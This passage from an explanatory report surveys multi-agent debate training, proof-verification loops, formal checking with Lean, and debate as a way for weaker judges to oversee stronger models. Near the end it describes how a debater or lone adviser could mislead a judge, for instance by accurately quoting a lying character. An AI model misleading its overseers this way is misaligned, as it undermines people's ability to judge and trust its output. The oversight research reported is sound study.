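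More recent work trains the debaters themselves. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, had three copies of a small model debate mathematics problems. A program then separated the final responses that matched the majority answer from those that didn't, and the researchers trained the model to prefer the majority's reasoning. The training used no answer key. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with their most successful method for it:

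| Test | One answer, before | Debate, before | One answer, after | Debate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 22.9% | 32.8% | 46.0% | 59.7% |
| GSM8K | 57.9% | 74.0% | 77.4% | 81.9% |
| MathQA | 29.7% | 44.6% | 51.2% | 69.3% |

A single answer from the trained model was more accurate than a six-call debate among untrained copies. Training takes compute up front, but the trained model then needs only one call. Debate between trained copies added another 4.5 to 18 points, though the table doesn't show how much of that gain voting alone would have achieved.

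The starting scores are low partly because each response was limited to 256 tokens. Li and colleagues measured 48.4% on MATH for Llama 3.1 8B with a limit of 4,096. Some of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the limit, although Samanta and colleagues report that gains persisted without it. A more basic concern is that the training rewards agreement, so if most copies share a misconception, the model learns to prefer it. This risk is greater for factual questions than for arithmetic.

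*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reports that debate-trained agents also improve mixed panels. Five agents running on two small Qwen models averaged 52.4% on four tests without this training, and every panel that included trained agents did better. The best panel averaged 56.9%, but it also left out the weaker model, so the whole gain can't be attributed to training.

Pavlíček and colleagues describe a study that tried 15 models as both writers and verifiers. A verifier's accuracy depended on its own ability to solve the problem, and stronger writers made errors that were much harder to detect. These results favour pairing a strong critic with a weak writer, but the weak writer is then hard to justify, as the clinical study found when GPT-5.4-mini combined other models' answers.

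### Proofs

Mathematical proofs suit critique unusually well because every step is on the page. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. A prover writes a complete proof.
2. A verifier, often the same model with a different prompt, reads it line by line and lists wrong or unjustified steps.
3. A reviser corrects those steps, or explains why an objection is mistaken.
4. The verifier reads the new version. The program accepts a proof that passes several checks in a row and abandons one that keeps failing.

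The repeated checks guard against a verifier that misses an error once by chance. They can't help with an error that it never notices.

Yichen Huang and Lin Yang tried a loop of this kind on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They reported that it solved five of the six with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. When the same models instead wrote 32 proofs and selected the best, they earned 21% to 38% of the marks. The loop's lead over sampling is far larger than any that debate has achieved on exam questions, but six problems are a small test, and a long loop can use more computation than 32 attempts.

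For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier as well as a prover. A verifier rewarded only for predicting the right mark can give a flawed proof a low mark but invent the reason. DeepSeek therefore trained a further check on whether the faults the verifier reported were real, which addresses the problem CriticGPT had with imaginary bugs. The prover then learned to assess and correct its own proofs before submitting them. Using a lot of computation per problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult North American mathematics competition for undergraduates.

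Unlike competition problems, research problems may not have solutions. In early 2026 Google DeepMind described Aletheia, a research system built on Gemini that generates, verifies and revises proofs. The company ran it on about 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's questions. Mathematicians graded 200 of the solutions that had passed the system's own checks. They judged about two thirds fundamentally flawed and found that only 13 correctly answered the question Erdős had meant.

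The verifier's error rate is only part of the explanation. Most of these problems were probably beyond the system, and nearly all its attempts were false proofs. This is the reverse of the base-rate problem in cross-examination: when most proofs are false, even a verifier that rarely errs can accept many false proofs for each correct one. A mathematician therefore can't use near-perfect scores on competition problems to judge how far to trust an accepted proof of something new.

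A formal proof checker such as Lean removes this uncertainty about validity. The prover writes the proof in a programming language, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, so a persuasive explanation can't get an invalid step accepted. If Lean rejects a step, the error message gives the prover reliable feedback, which no model critic can guarantee.

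Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, because there are no negative numbers. Someone who translates a problem about ordinary subtraction without noticing this may get a valid proof of a different theorem. A missing condition can also turn a hard problem into a trivial one. Many of the Aletheia solutions had the same defect in ordinary language, giving technically correct answers to an unintended reading of the question. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, although that is usually much less work than checking the proof.

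### When the judge can't read the source

In the experiments so far, the agents and the judge could usually read the same material. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) withheld the material from the judge, which is closer to the original AI safety proposal for debate. Two copies of a model read a long story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

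| Judge | Without debate or text | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 88% |

The scores without debate are low because the judges were close to guessing between two answers. The 28-point gain in each row therefore includes everything they learned about the story from the quotations. To measure the value of opposition, Khan and colleagues also tested a single adviser who argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Debate also did better than the single adviser, since an opponent can quote the passage that a misleading adviser leaves out.

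Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate beat the single adviser on every kind of task. It also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

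These experiments model a situation in which the judge cannot read the source, perhaps because it is too long or too technical. If the judge can read it, a fair test would compare debate with having the judge spend the same computation reading the source. Verifying quotations also protects against only one kind of fabrication. Pavlíček and colleagues, who adapted the quotation check for their Tribunal, point out that in a similar system it establishes only that the words are in the source. For example, a debater could mislead the judge by accurately quoting a character who is lying.
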